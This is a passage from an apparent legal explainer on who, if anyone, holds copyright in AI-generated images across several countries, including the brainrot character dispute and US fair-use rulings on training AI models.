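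The third logo shows how much the Munich court's approach differs from the Beijing court's. Li's last revision asked for a shy expression and a cool pose, which is no more exact than asking for a more artistic bell. The Munich judge considered what each instruction left open, while the Beijing judges considered the process as a whole and found that Li had exercised taste. Munich's approach fits the European definition better, because a person's taste does not express their personality in a picture unless it leaves an identifiable mark there.

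The requirement that the user's creativity dominate the whole output is more doubtful. The Court of Justice protects parts of a work if they express the author's own creation, so a user who determined only the handshake might have a claim to that part. A higher court could correct this, since a local court's ruling does not bind other German judges.

### The Moscow wine pictures

Russian law also ties copyright to a person's creative work. In a decision that became known in August 2026, a Moscow court considered *Mona Lisa with Wine* and *Statue of Liberty with Wine*, which a seller had printed on T-shirts and mugs. The man who claimed the images had fed a reproduction of the painting and a photograph of the statue into a neural network. He replaced the statue's torch with a wine glass and changed the Mona Lisa's mouth, the outline of her face and the position of her hand. He also tousled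 her hair, put bags and cosmetic patches under her eyes, and gave her painted nails and a glass.

The court dismissed his claim. According to Malay Mail (2026), the court called prompts "simple mechanical actions" and said that his only contribution was clarifying commands. It also noted that tousled hair, puffy faces and wine glasses are common in art and the media.

This reasoning would exclude almost every picture made by prompting, however exact the instructions, but the facts didn't require such a broad rule. The man specified several changes to particular parts of an existing picture, which is more than the Prague claimant did and resembles the regional editing that the US Copyright Office has accepted in principle. The familiarity of the ideas is also a weak objection, since many protected paintings show people drinking wine. The decision could have rested on the narrower ground that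 he chose what to change but the network determined how the changes looked.

Zuykov's *Court recognizes deepfake video as subject to copyright law* describes an earlier Russian ruling that, by contrast, protected a video made with face-swapping software. It also cites guidance from Russia's Supreme Court that creativity does not depend on whether the author worked by hand. The two rulings can be reconciled because people had written and filmed the video before the software altered it.

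### Britain's section 9(3)

A user who fails all these tests may still get copyright in Britain. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever makes the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, even though no human created it.

The person who makes the arrangements for an image from a general-purpose generator will usually be the user who typed the prompt, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The developer has a rival claim. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court held that the programmer of a computer pool game had made the arrangements for the pictures that appeared on screen during play, and that the player had contributed nothing artistic. But the programmer had drawn the balls, the table and the cue and written the rules for combining them, whereas the engineers behind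 Stable Diffusion did not draw the things users ask it to depict. The user therefore has a better claim than the player did, though no British court has tested it on a text-to-image model.

In the UK, copyright in a computer-generated work lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which it was made, while copyright in an ordinary artistic work lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work also lacks a human author's moral right to be credited. A user who controls the picture closely enough to be its real author gets life plus 70 years, but one who types a few words may get only the 50 years.

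This protection depends on a provision, section 9(3), that may contradict itself. It applies only to original works, and since 1988 British courts have adopted the European test, under which an original work expresses its author's creative choices and "personal touch". A work with no human author seems to fail that test. The UK government acknowledges the problem but thinks a court would be unlikely to decide that the section can never apply, because Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect. A judge could perhaps ask whether the picture would count as original if a person had made it, but nobody knows whether a court would take that approach.

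Parliament introduced the rule to encourage investment in AI, and had weather maps and statistical data in mind as well as art. Such material was expensive to produce in the 1980s. In the consultation that ended in February 2025, 78% of online respondents to the question about the protection opposed keeping it, many because they feared competition from large numbers of machine-made works. OpenAI said that removing the protection would not affect it. But 41% of those who answered a question about their own organisation expected its removal to cause some harm, most often through confusion about what the law would then protect.

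In March 2026, the UK government proposed to abolish the protection unless evidence of its value emerges, while keeping copyright for works that people make with AI's help. Ministers had kept the rule in 2022 because they saw no evidence that it caused harm. It remains in force unless Parliament changes the law. Abolition would affect AI-generated pictures and text most, because AI-generated music and video could still qualify under separate rules for sound recordings and films, which do not require creativity.

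### Ukraine's separate right

Ukraine avoided the contradiction in British law by not requiring originality. Since January 2023, its copyright statute has included a special right in "non-original objects generated by a computer program". The object must differ from existing similar objects, and the program must have formed it without a person's direct participation. If a person creates a work using a computer, ordinary copyright applies instead.

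The special right lasts for 25 years from the start of the year after generation and includes no moral rights. It can belong to the program's author, to someone who has acquired the rights in the program, or to a lawful user of it. Stability AI and the person who typed the heron prompt could therefore both claim it, so the terms of the program's licence matter a great deal. The condition about participation is also hard to apply, because a user who types a prompt takes some part in the process and the statute does not define when participation becomes direct.

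### Two registrations with an AI co-author

The Indian and Canadian copyright offices have registered *Suryast*, the sunset image that Ankit Sahni restyled with the RAGHAV app, although the US Copyright Office refused it. India rejected an application that named RAGHAV as the only author, but in November 2020 it accepted one that named Sahni and RAGHAV together. A year later the Indian office sent Sahni a notice of withdrawal and asked him to explain the app's legal status. Indian law, much like Britain's, treats "the person who causes the work to be created" as the author of a computer-generated work. That rule could have supported Sahni's claim to authorship but not RAGHAV's, because the app is not a person.

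Canada registered the picture in December 2021, again with both names. The Canadian office does not examine whether a work qualifies for copyright or whether the applicant has named the right author, so the registration is little guide to whether Canadian law accepts an AI author. In July 2024, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa asked the Federal Court to cancel the registration or remove RAGHAV from it. The clinic's concern was partly practical, because a certificate serves as evidence of copyright until someone disproves it. An AI co-author would also make the length of protection impossible to calculate, since the term for a joint work runs from the death of the last surviving author.

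### One picture in several countries

No single copyright applies worldwide. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, requires each member country to protect foreign authors as it protects its own. Each country applies its own law when someone claims protection there, even if the law differs where the work originated. The convention does not define an author, so members can disagree about whether writing a prompt makes someone the author of the resulting image.

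Suppose a user in Shanghai makes the night-bus heron image with Stable Diffusion, revises the prompt and settings several times, saves every version and posts the result online. The table shows the probable legal position in five countries.

| Country | Does the user have a right? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| China | Probably, if the court follows *Li v. Liu* | The user's life plus 50 years |
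| United States | No, if prompts and settings are the user's only contribution | No protection |
| Germany | Probably not, unless the user's choices dominate the picture | No protection |
| Britain | Probably, while section 9(3) remains in force and if it works as Parliament intended | 50 years |
| Ukraine | Possibly the special right, if the law covers pictures generated abroad | 25 years |

An American company could then sell posters of the heron in Texas without the user's permission, but not in Shanghai. The user could sue in an American court without first registering the picture, because that requirement generally applies only to US works, but the judge would still ask whether the picture has an author under American law. Applying American law can also favor a foreign work. In *Hasbro Bradley v. Sparkle Toys* (1985), the Second Circuit protected toys designed in Japan even though Japanese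 law may have given them no copyright.

A picture can also have more protection abroad than at home. If an American makes the heron with a single prompt, copyright in the heron itself does not stop anyone in the United States from copying it, but the American may have 50 years of protection in Britain. Many countries shorten a foreign work's protection to match the term in its country of origin, but the British statute exempts computer-generated works from this reduction. Ukraine's special right is not copyright, so the Berne Convention does not oblige other countries to recognise it.

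Publishing online makes these differences harder to manage, because one upload can reach all five countries. Courts normally consider infringement country by country, so a Chinese ruling against the poster company would not make its American sales unlawful. The company might block visitors or refuse orders from China. It would also need to check where its other customers live, since selling the same heron mug could require the user's permission in Leeds but not in Houston.

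## Who owns an AI-made image, and what public-domain status means

In the United States, copyright protects only the parts of an AI-made picture whose expression a person determined. That person is the first owner of the copyright in those parts, and ownership can pass to an employer, a client or a buyer. If no person determined any of the expression, there is no copyright to own, whatever the people involved have agreed.

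### The user, the employer and the client

The user's best argument is that the generator is a tool, like a camera, and whoever directs a tool is the author. Under the Copyright Office's test, this argument succeeds only for the parts of the picture that the user controlled. Serpieri (2025), an Italian lawyer, compares a user without that control to a client who commissions a work. He contrasts this with a Paris appeal ruling on sculptures by Maurizio Cattelan, under which an artist can remain the author when someone else does the physical work, provided that person only follows the artist's directions.

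An employer owns the copyright in what its employees make as part of their jobs, but only if the work qualifies for copyright. If an employee of a greetings-card company types one prompt and keeps the first image of a heron that the AI generator produces, the company gets no more rights in the image than the employee would have had.

A client who commissions a picture has a weaker position. The picture is a work made for hire only if both sides sign an agreement saying so and it belongs to one of nine listed categories, such as a contribution to a magazine or an illustration for another author's book. A stand-alone poster is not on the list, so the client needs the freelancer to sign over the copyright. If the freelancer generated the whole poster from a prompt, the client may pay for the rights and still be unable to stop a competitor from copying it. The client could sue the freelancer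 for breaking a promise to deliver a copyrightable work, but the promise would not bind the competitor. The law firm Loeb & Loeb reports in *What Gen AI court rulings mean for content owners and creators* that careful content owners now require substantial human involvement in AI material to support their claims to own it.

### The developer

The developer can argue that its engineers built the system that determined the expression. American courts accepted a similar argument for video games in the early 1980s, when they held that a game's maker owned the copyright in its moving display even though each player's moves changed what appeared on the screen. The maker had created the spaceships and the backgrounds, and the player only affected which of them appeared and when.

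In *Design Data v. Unigate* (2017), a case that didn't involve an image generator, the Ninth Circuit said a program's copyright might extend to its output if the program does the "lion's share" of the work and the user's part is so marginal that the output reflects the program's contents. An image generator does most of the work, so its developer has a good argument on the first condition. The developer's argument that the output reflects the program's contents is much weaker, because engineers at a company like Stability AI don't write the subjects of images into the model's weights.

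In *Authors and Machines* (2019), Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo offered a more general way to divide authorship between designers and users. They argued that an author must both conceive a work and execute it, though an assistant or a machine may do the execution on the author's behalf. A user who plans a picture and uses a program to carry out the plan is its author. If the user merely presses a button, the designer may be the author instead, provided the designer's plan covers the resulting expression. Sometimes neither contributes enough to be an author alone, and then the work has no author unless the two were really collaborating.

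Suppose our illustrator builds a website that assembles greeting cards from her own drawings of herons, hats and bus stops, following her rules for colour and placement. A visitor presses a button and gets a card. On this theory, the illustrator has a strong claim to the card, even if she never foresaw that exact combination. The developer of a general image generator has no such plan, and a user who types "heron in a raincoat" has only an idea for a picture. Ginsburg and Budiardjo wrote before text-to-image models became popular, but their approach leads to the convincing conclusion that the night-bus heron probably has no author.

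### The artists whose work trained the model

Copyright does not give people a share of everything their work helped to make possible. This weakens the artists' best argument, which is that the model could not have drawn the heron without their pictures, even though that is true of the training data as a whole.

The illustrator cannot claim joint authorship because she and the user never intended to share it. American courts apply this requirement strictly, even to people who worked together. In *Thomson v. Larson* (1998), the Second Circuit rejected a claim by a dramaturg who had helped rewrite the musical *Rent*, because its author, Jonathan Larson, had never intended to share authorship with her. In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim by a consultant who had written some of the dialogue for the film *Malcolm X*. The illustrator's case is far weaker than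 either of theirs, because she finished her painting before the user began typing the prompt.

Joint ownership would also have strange results, because each co-owner can normally license a work without asking the others, as long as they share the profits. If everyone in the training data co-owned the night-bus heron, a poster company could get permission from any one of several million people and would have little reason to ask the illustrator.

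The artists could argue instead that the output is a derivative work. Getty Images made this argument in comments to the US Patent and Trademark Office in 2020, three years before it sued Stability AI. Courts have expected plaintiffs to point to specific copying in the output. A group of authors that included Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates claimed that everything ChatGPT wrote infringed the books used to train it. The Decoder's *AI and copyright* reports that a California judge rejected most of their claims, and that they could not identify specific copied passages. In May 2026 a New York judge dismissed a claim by the musician Tony Justice that songs from Udio, an AI music service, were unauthorised derivative works. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit* (2026), the complaint lacked specific allegations, and the judge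 gave Justice 30 days to add them. An illustrator would avoid this problem if she could show an output that matches her painting.

A copyright owner who proves that a user's AI-made picture infringes her copyright still owns her original expression, but she does not become the owner of the picture. The user cannot claim copyright in any part of the picture that uses her expression unlawfully. The same rule applies to people who write without AI. In January 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff held that a writer could not separately copyright scenes he said he had contributed to *Top Gun: Maverick*, because the scenes belonged to a fictional universe that Paramount owned (Bloomberg Law, *Paramount Defeats Writer's 'Top Gun*, 2026).

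### What the terms of service give the user

Developers have mostly avoided ownership disputes with their customers by giving up their own claims to the images. The table compares four companies' terms in force in 2025. Companies revise these terms often, so the version the user accepted is the one that applies.

| Generator | Who owns the output | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and DALL·E (OpenAI) | The user, to whom OpenAI assigns its rights, "if any" | Other users may get similar output, which the assignment does not cover |
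| Midjourney | The user, as far as the law allows | A company with over $1 million in yearly revenue needs a more expensive plan to own its pictures; Midjourney receives a permanent licence to use prompts and pictures |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Stability AI) | The user, as far as the law allows | A business with over $1 million in yearly revenue needs a separate licence for the model |
| Gemini's developer service (Google) | Google claims no ownership | Google may generate the same or similar content for others |

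OpenAI's words "if any" matter because an assignment transfers only the rights the assignor has. A developer with no copyright in the heron image therefore has none to transfer. Congress sets the conditions for copyright, and private parties cannot waive them by agreement.

These terms still have some value to users. OpenAI probably couldn't assign its rights in a picture to a customer and then sue that customer for selling it. Midjourney might close the account of a large company that uses a cheap plan, or sue it for breach of contract. But a stranger who finds the heron picture on a blog hasn't agreed to them. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit explained that a copyright is "a right against the world", whereas a contract generally affects only the people who made it.

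The court in *ProCD* enforced a licence that restricted what a buyer could do with telephone listings, although no copyright covered them. A website that sells AI pictures could similarly try to make customers promise not to resell them, but this might not work everywhere. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that federal copyright law overrode a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions.

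Most of these contracts come from American companies. Vessia (2026) compares AI providers' terms with American, European and Italian law and finds a "Washington effect" that conflicts with European rules, particularly on moral rights and on artists' right to opt out of AI training. In Italy, for example, an author cannot sign away the right to be recognised as the author.

### What a stranger may do with an unprotected picture

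If no copyright covers a picture, anyone may print it, crop it, recolour it, sell it or build a new work on it, without paying or giving credit. The person who generated it may do the same but cannot stop anyone else, even by adding a copyright notice. Someone who paints a hat on an uncopyrighted picture of a heron can own the copyright in the hat, but anyone may still use the original picture.

An image's public-domain status does not entitle anyone to a copy, so the user who generated it can keep the file private or charge for access. Someone who already has a copy may not know how the picture was made, and therefore whether it is free to use. A picture that looks machine-made may include hand painting that may be protected by copyright, or it may come from a country where the user has rights in it. Someone who wants a similar picture might do better to generate a new one.

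Other laws can restrict the use of a picture that has no copyright. If a café uses the heron as its logo, trademark law can stop a rival café from using it in a way that confuses customers, though people may still hang the picture on their walls. The Supreme Court has limited attempts to use trademark law as a substitute for copyright. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), it let a company copy a television series whose copyright had expired and sell the result under its own name.

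An AI picture might also contain a famous brand's logo. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* describes a December 2025 ruling in New York that a company can bring a claim for trademark dilution, the weakening of a famous mark, when an AI system puts the mark on material the company did not produce.

Many American states also give people a right of publicity, which covers commercial use of their identity. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the Ninth Circuit let the game-show host Vanna White sue over an advertisement in which a robot wore a blonde wig and stood beside a game board like the one on her show. Using a generated picture of a recognisable actor to sell umbrellas could lead to the same kind of claim, even if nobody owns the picture.

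An AI-generated image can also infringe someone else's copyright even if it has none of its own, because a machine can reproduce expression that a person created. At a Tesla event in 2024, Elon Musk displayed an AI-generated image that resembled a publicity still for *Blade Runner 2049*. Alcon Entertainment, which owns the film's copyright, sued. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss the infringement claim. If someone copied Musk's image onto T-shirts and sold them, they could not defend against Alcon by showing that a machine had made the image.

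### A poster made from three parts

Suppose a designer makes a poster for a bus company. She generates the background, a wet street at night, from a short prompt. She draws a heron by hand in ink, places it to the left under a street lamp, and fits the words "Ride the night bus" and a list of fares around it.

The designer owns the ink heron just as she would if the rest of the poster were blank, but nobody owns the image of the street. She may also own the layout if her arrangement of the parts is creative enough, though a centred picture with a title above it probably wouldn't qualify. The slogan is too short for copyright, and the fares are facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

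A rival can cut the street out of the poster and put a fox in front of it without taking anything she owns. Tracing the heron infringes her copyright, whatever background the tracing is placed on. Infringement is less certain if a rival uses a new street and a new bird but copies the arrangement. Copyright in an arrangement of simple or unprotected elements is narrow, and some courts would require the two layouts to be almost identical to find infringement. Copying the whole poster infringes at least the copyright in the drawing, even though the background is free to use.

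If the designer is an employee, the bus company owns the copyright in the heron and the layout from the start. If she is a freelancer, she owns it until she signs it over. Either way, the company cannot stop others from using the image of the street. It should know this, particularly if it plans to print the image on the side of every bus.

### Disclosure and disclaimers

To register the poster, the designer must disclose to the Copyright Office that the street is AI-generated and exclude it from her claim, under the Office's March 2023 guidance. She would list herself as the author of the drawing and the arrangement, and describe the AI-generated street in the form's section for excluded material. She should not name the generator or its developer as a co-author.

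She loses nothing by making this disclaimer if the street has no copyright anyway. The choice is harder for people who, like Jason Allen, believe that their prompts made them authors.

People who registered a work without mentioning AI can correct the record by filing a supplementary registration. If they don't, the Copyright Office may cancel the registration when it finds out. A court can also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information and the Office would have refused the application had it known the truth. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that this rule excuses honest mistakes about the law as well as about the facts. An artist who left out the AI's role because she misunderstood the guidance might therefore keep her registration, but probably not if she hid it deliberately.

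Losing a registration can ruin a lawsuit over a US work. Owners also usually cannot recover statutory damages or legal fees for infringement that began before they registered the work. Without statutory damages, suing over a single picture is often not worthwhile.

### Tung Tung Tung Sahur

A California lawsuit over an internet meme raises most of these questions. "Italian brainrot" is a cast of AI-generated creatures with mock-Italian names that spread on TikTok and elsewhere in early 2025. Tung Tung Tung Sahur, one of the most popular, is a wooden figure with a face, human limbs and a baseball bat. WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) explains that he is a kentongan, an Indonesian drum that people strike during Ramadan to wake their neighbours for the pre-dawn meal. Fernanda Bagas Indrastata, a young Indonesian who calls himself Noxa, made him with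 seven prompts in 15 minutes.

Mementum Lab, a French company that represents Noxa, asked the makers of *Steal a Brainrot*, a Roblox game that has had more than 25 million people playing at once, to pay for a licence. According to GamesBeat's *Who owns brainrot?* (2026), the makers removed the character in September 2025 and restored him after a two-month legal review. In November, Spyder Games, one of the companies behind the game, sued Mementum, arguing that nobody owns the character. Epic Games instead licensed him for *Fortnite*, where he appeared in April 2026.

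#### The copyright argument

Spyder argues that an image generator made the character and that typing prompts is not authorship. Mementum's lawyer, Steven Stein, replies that a drawing that takes 30 seconds can have copyright, so the short time Noxa spent should not matter. Stein is right about the time, but a person who draws for 30 seconds determines every line. GamesBeat's *The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur is testing the limits* (2026) quotes some of Noxa's prompts from a Mementum filing in Europe. Noxa started with "draw a pentungan sahur with a face and legs", and later asked for "a patrol pentungan with a single human leg". These prompts specify what the figure should have, but leave the look of its face, its proportions and its pose to the system. Under the Copyright Office's approach, they would almost certainly not be enough to make Noxa the author.

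Mementum has a better argument based on what Noxa contributed apart from the picture. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the company relies on the characters' names, backstories, voices and music, and on Noxa's use of his own culture. American courts protect some characters separately from any one picture of them. The Ninth Circuit requires a character to have physical as well as conceptual qualities, to stay recognisable wherever it appears, and to be especially distinctive. It held in 2015 that the Batmobile qualified. Noxa could argue that he conceived a character and that the generator only illustrated it. But copyright doesn't protect a name by itself or an idea such as a walking drum. If the court also disregards the machine-made appearance, Spyder may have copied little that is protected.

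Mark McKenna, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told NPR that the character could still have a chance at copyright because the standard for originality is low. That low standard does not address Spyder's main objection, which is that the creative parts were not Noxa's.

#### The trademark argument

Mementum has not tried to register a US copyright in the character. Instead, it counterclaimed for trademark infringement in April 2026. Stein treats the *Fortnite* deal as critical evidence that the character works as a brand. Aaron Moss, a lawyer for Spyder, calls such deals "naked licensing", which means licensing a mark without controlling the quality of what the licensee makes and can destroy the mark. He says Mementum just accepted uses that were already under way.

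Timing is also a problem. American trademark rights come from using a sign to sell something, and *Steal a Brainrot* featured the character before Epic's licensed version existed. Law360's *AI 'Brainrot' Fight Tests Copyright, TM Reach Of Viral Memes* raises the question of whether a character can become a trademark after it has gone viral. If millions of people knew Tung Tung Tung Sahur as a shared joke, Mementum will find it hard to prove that they saw him as a sign of one company's products. McKenna considers it a misuse of trademark law to rely on it to avoid the hard questions in copyright.

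Spyder's position is less radical than its slogan that brainrot should stay free for everyone. It has sued the maker of a similar *Fortnite* game for copying its artwork, level design and selection of game elements, according to Insider Gaming's *Steal A Brainrot Developers Sue Fortnite Copycat*. The two lawsuits are consistent because, just as the designer can own her layout without owning the street, Spyder can own what it created for its game without owning brainrot itself.

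#### Where the dispute stands

The California court may never decide who owns the character. Mementum has promised not to sue Spyder for copyright infringement over specified uses, and in June 2026 it asked the judge to dismiss Spyder's copyright claim, arguing that no dispute remained. Moss says Mementum wants to avoid a ruling that would "neuter their business". The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Already v. Nike* (2013), where Nike's promise not to sue ended a challenge to its trademark. But Nike's promise was very broad and covered future products. If Mementum's promise leaves out something Spyder plans to do, such as a film, the copyright claim has a better chance of surviving.

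Spyder has also asked the judge to dismiss the trademark counterclaim. In July the judge let both sides amend their claims and set a hearing on both motions for 23 September. No ruling had appeared by early December.

Stein says Mementum has "a full suite of rights abroad", and he has pointed to Italy's 2025 amendment as a sign that European law supports its position. A judge in Genoa has since cast doubt on that, refusing on 6 November 2026 to order two companies to stop selling brainrot trading cards, figures and sticker albums. *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that the claimants were a French rights-management company and two creators, one in Indonesia and one in Brazil. The published order leaves out the companies' names, but the description fits Mementum and Noxa.

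The claimants' main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session of about 14 minutes, with six prompts and a seventh whose result they had discarded. They also filed an unsigned list of characters. The judge found that this did not show a likely copyright and ordered them to pay about €8,059 towards the other side's legal costs. Coraggio (2026), in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI*, draws the practical lesson that creators must also be able to prove their authorship. Better records might not have changed the outcome, though, because they would still have shown only six short prompts. The order is provisional, and the claimants have reserved an unfair competition claim for a full trial.

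## Is training on copyrighted images fair use in the United States?

An artist whose painting was used to train an image generator owns no share of the pictures it makes, but she may be able to sue the developer for copying the painting for training. The developer will usually argue that the copying was fair use. As of early December 2026, no American court had decided whether that defence applies to image generators. The closest rulings concern books and legal summaries.

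Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to prove it. Judges weigh the four factors (purpose, nature of the work, amount taken and market effect) together rather than counting how many favour each side. Purpose and market effect usually decide the case. Suppose the illustrator sues a company that downloaded her heron painting, trained a model on it and now sells subscriptions to the model.

### The first factor after *Warhol v. Goldsmith*

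Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later, *Vanity Fair* paid $400 to use the photograph as an artist's reference for one illustration. Andy Warhol made that illustration and 15 other works from the photograph. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's publisher, Condé Nast, paid the Andy Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put one of those other works, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative issue, and Goldsmith received nothing.

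In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. The Foundation had a good argument under the law as many courts had applied it until then. *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) had described a transformative use as one that adds "new expression, meaning, or message", and Warhol had arguably turned a vulnerable young man into an icon. The Court treated new meaning as relevant but not enough, because almost every adaptation adds some, and the right to license adaptations belongs to the original's copyright owner.

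Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, considered only the licence to Condé Nast and gave no opinion on whether Warhol could make or exhibit the portraits. Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's licensed image both served as portraits of Prince to accompany magazine stories about him. When a copy and its original have much the same purpose and the copying is commercial, the copier needs some further justification. A parodist has one because a parody must borrow from the work it mocks, but Warhol had no particular need to use Goldsmith's photograph.

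Developers of image generators can therefore no longer win the first factor just by showing that the outputs look new. They have to rely on a difference in purpose, and *Warhol* supports arguments on both sides. The company will argue, much as OpenAI did in its comment to the federal inquiry, that the use in dispute is the copying of the heron into a training set, where only a program reads it. The illustrator will reply that the company copied her painting so that its customers could generate illustrations, which they use for the same things she sells hers for.

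The first factor will probably depend on which of these two descriptions a court adopts, and *Warhol* doesn't settle that question. Warhol's silkscreen was itself the product that competed with the photograph, so the Court had no intermediate step to consider.

### What two California judges decided about books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), three authors sued the developer of the Claude chatbot. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. On 23 June, Judge William Alsup ruled on each use separately. He held that training on the books was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" and compared the model to a reader who aspires to be a writer. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and destroyed. He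 held that keeping the pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against 13 authors whose books Meta had taken from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. He too found the training highly transformative. Unlike Alsup, he treated the downloading as part of the training, since Meta downloaded the books for that purpose. But he warned that companies in Meta's position would often lose, and said Meta had won because these authors "made the wrong arguments".

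Both rulings help developers of image generators on the first factor, but less than they may appear to. Chhabria stressed that Llama could edit an email, translate a passage or write computer code, and most of these uses have nothing to do with selling novels. An image generator is trained on pictures and mainly makes pictures. Alsup noted that the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing text had reached Claude's users, and said it would have been a different case if they had. Image-makers do allege infringing outputs, as Disney does against Midjourney.

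Alsup's distinction between bought and pirated copies is hard to apply to the open web. The company in our example neither bought the heron painting nor took it from a pirate library. The illustrator posted the scan publicly online, which implies permission to view it but not to keep it on a server for commercial use.

The authors in *Bartz* also had bargaining power that many illustrators lack, because they had registered their copyrights in time to expose Anthropic to statutory damages. People who post pictures online seldom register them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and the settlement covered only books with timely registrations. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

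### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first appeals court to rule on AI training took the broader view of purpose. The case involved Ross Intelligence, a start-up whose search engine answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its main rival was Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the relevant passage.

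Contractors for Ross wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages, graded from "great" to irrelevant. The contractors based many questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the passages graded "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence.

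The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross pointed out that its users never saw a headnote. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the court accepted that the training step arguably made a slight difference, but found Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies used the headnotes to help researchers find relevant law.

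Ross also relied on the cases that excused the copying of software. The court replied that those defendants had to copy to reach material that copyright didn't protect. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," Montgomery-Reeves wrote. Ross could have written its questions from some ten million court opinions that it was free to use, but it chose the headnotes because they were quicker.

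The Third Circuit is not generally hostile to verbatim copying. In April 2026 it held that UpCodes, a website that republishes building codes, was likely to succeed with a fair use defence. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes that result largely to the failure of the codes' publisher to prove that the site was taking its market. Ross, by contrast, had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

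Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", because it returned existing passages and created no new expression. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists two other differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, namely that headnotes are not very creative and that Ross competed more directly with the owner of what it copied. Paintings are more creative than headnotes, so the first difference makes the case for fair use weaker for an image generator than for Ross. The effect of the second depends on the defendant. A company that sells stock illustrations from a generator competes with the illustrator much as Ross competed with Westlaw, but it is less clear whether a company that releases a general model for free does.

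Ross's system did not generate content, a difference that could help either side in a case about image generators. A court might find a generator more transformative than a search tool because it produces new works, which copyright exists to encourage. But users can use a generator's pictures in place of an illustrator's, whereas Ross's system gave them only public-domain text. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, a post for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) evidently expects the court's reasoning to extend to generative AI.

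Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection is serious for one-sentence summaries of the law, but it has little bearing on images, because a subject such as a heron can be painted in countless ways. Ross has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every step, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

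The Third Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The main image cases, including *Andersen v. Stability AI*, are in California, where judges can adopt or ignore its reasoning. Getty Images first sued Stability AI in Delaware but moved its case to California in 2025.

### Creative works, copied whole

The second factor favours the illustrator. Copyright protects imaginative works more strongly than factual ones, and a watercolour of a heron in a raincoat is highly imaginative. The company's best reply is that she had already published it, which slightly favours fair use. The owner of a product photograph on a white background would have a weaker argument. But the factor rarely matters much: it counted against Anthropic and Meta, which still won on training, and slightly in favour of Ross, which still lost.

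On the third factor, the illustrator can argue that the company copied her entire painting. The company will answer that courts ask whether the amount copied was reasonable for the purpose, and that Google lawfully scanned entire books. A model cannot learn much about composition from the corner of a picture. Both California judges accepted this reasoning for books.

The Third Circuit's distinction between copying that is necessary and copying that is merely easier gives the illustrator a better argument. Ross had copied only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court held that this was more than Ross needed, because it could have used the judicial opinions instead. She could argue that the company likewise didn't need her painting, because it could have used pictures that were free or licensed.

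In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on about 70 million images with Creative Commons licences, which let the public reuse a work on stated conditions. In their tests, people rated the results about as highly as those of Stable Diffusion 2, though the dataset was only around 3% of the size of LAION's English-language collection. Most of the images lacked usable captions, so the researchers generated new ones with BLIP-2, an AI model that others had trained partly on pictures from the web. The experiment therefore shows that a developer could have built a comparable model with far fewer unlicensed pictures, but not quite that it could have done so with none. The comparison was also with a system from 2022, and today's customers expect much more.

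A developer can fairly respond that fair use has never required a copier to prove it had no alternative. The illustrator's argument is strongest against a company whose arguments on the first factor are also weak, as Ross's were.

### Harm from pictures that copy nothing

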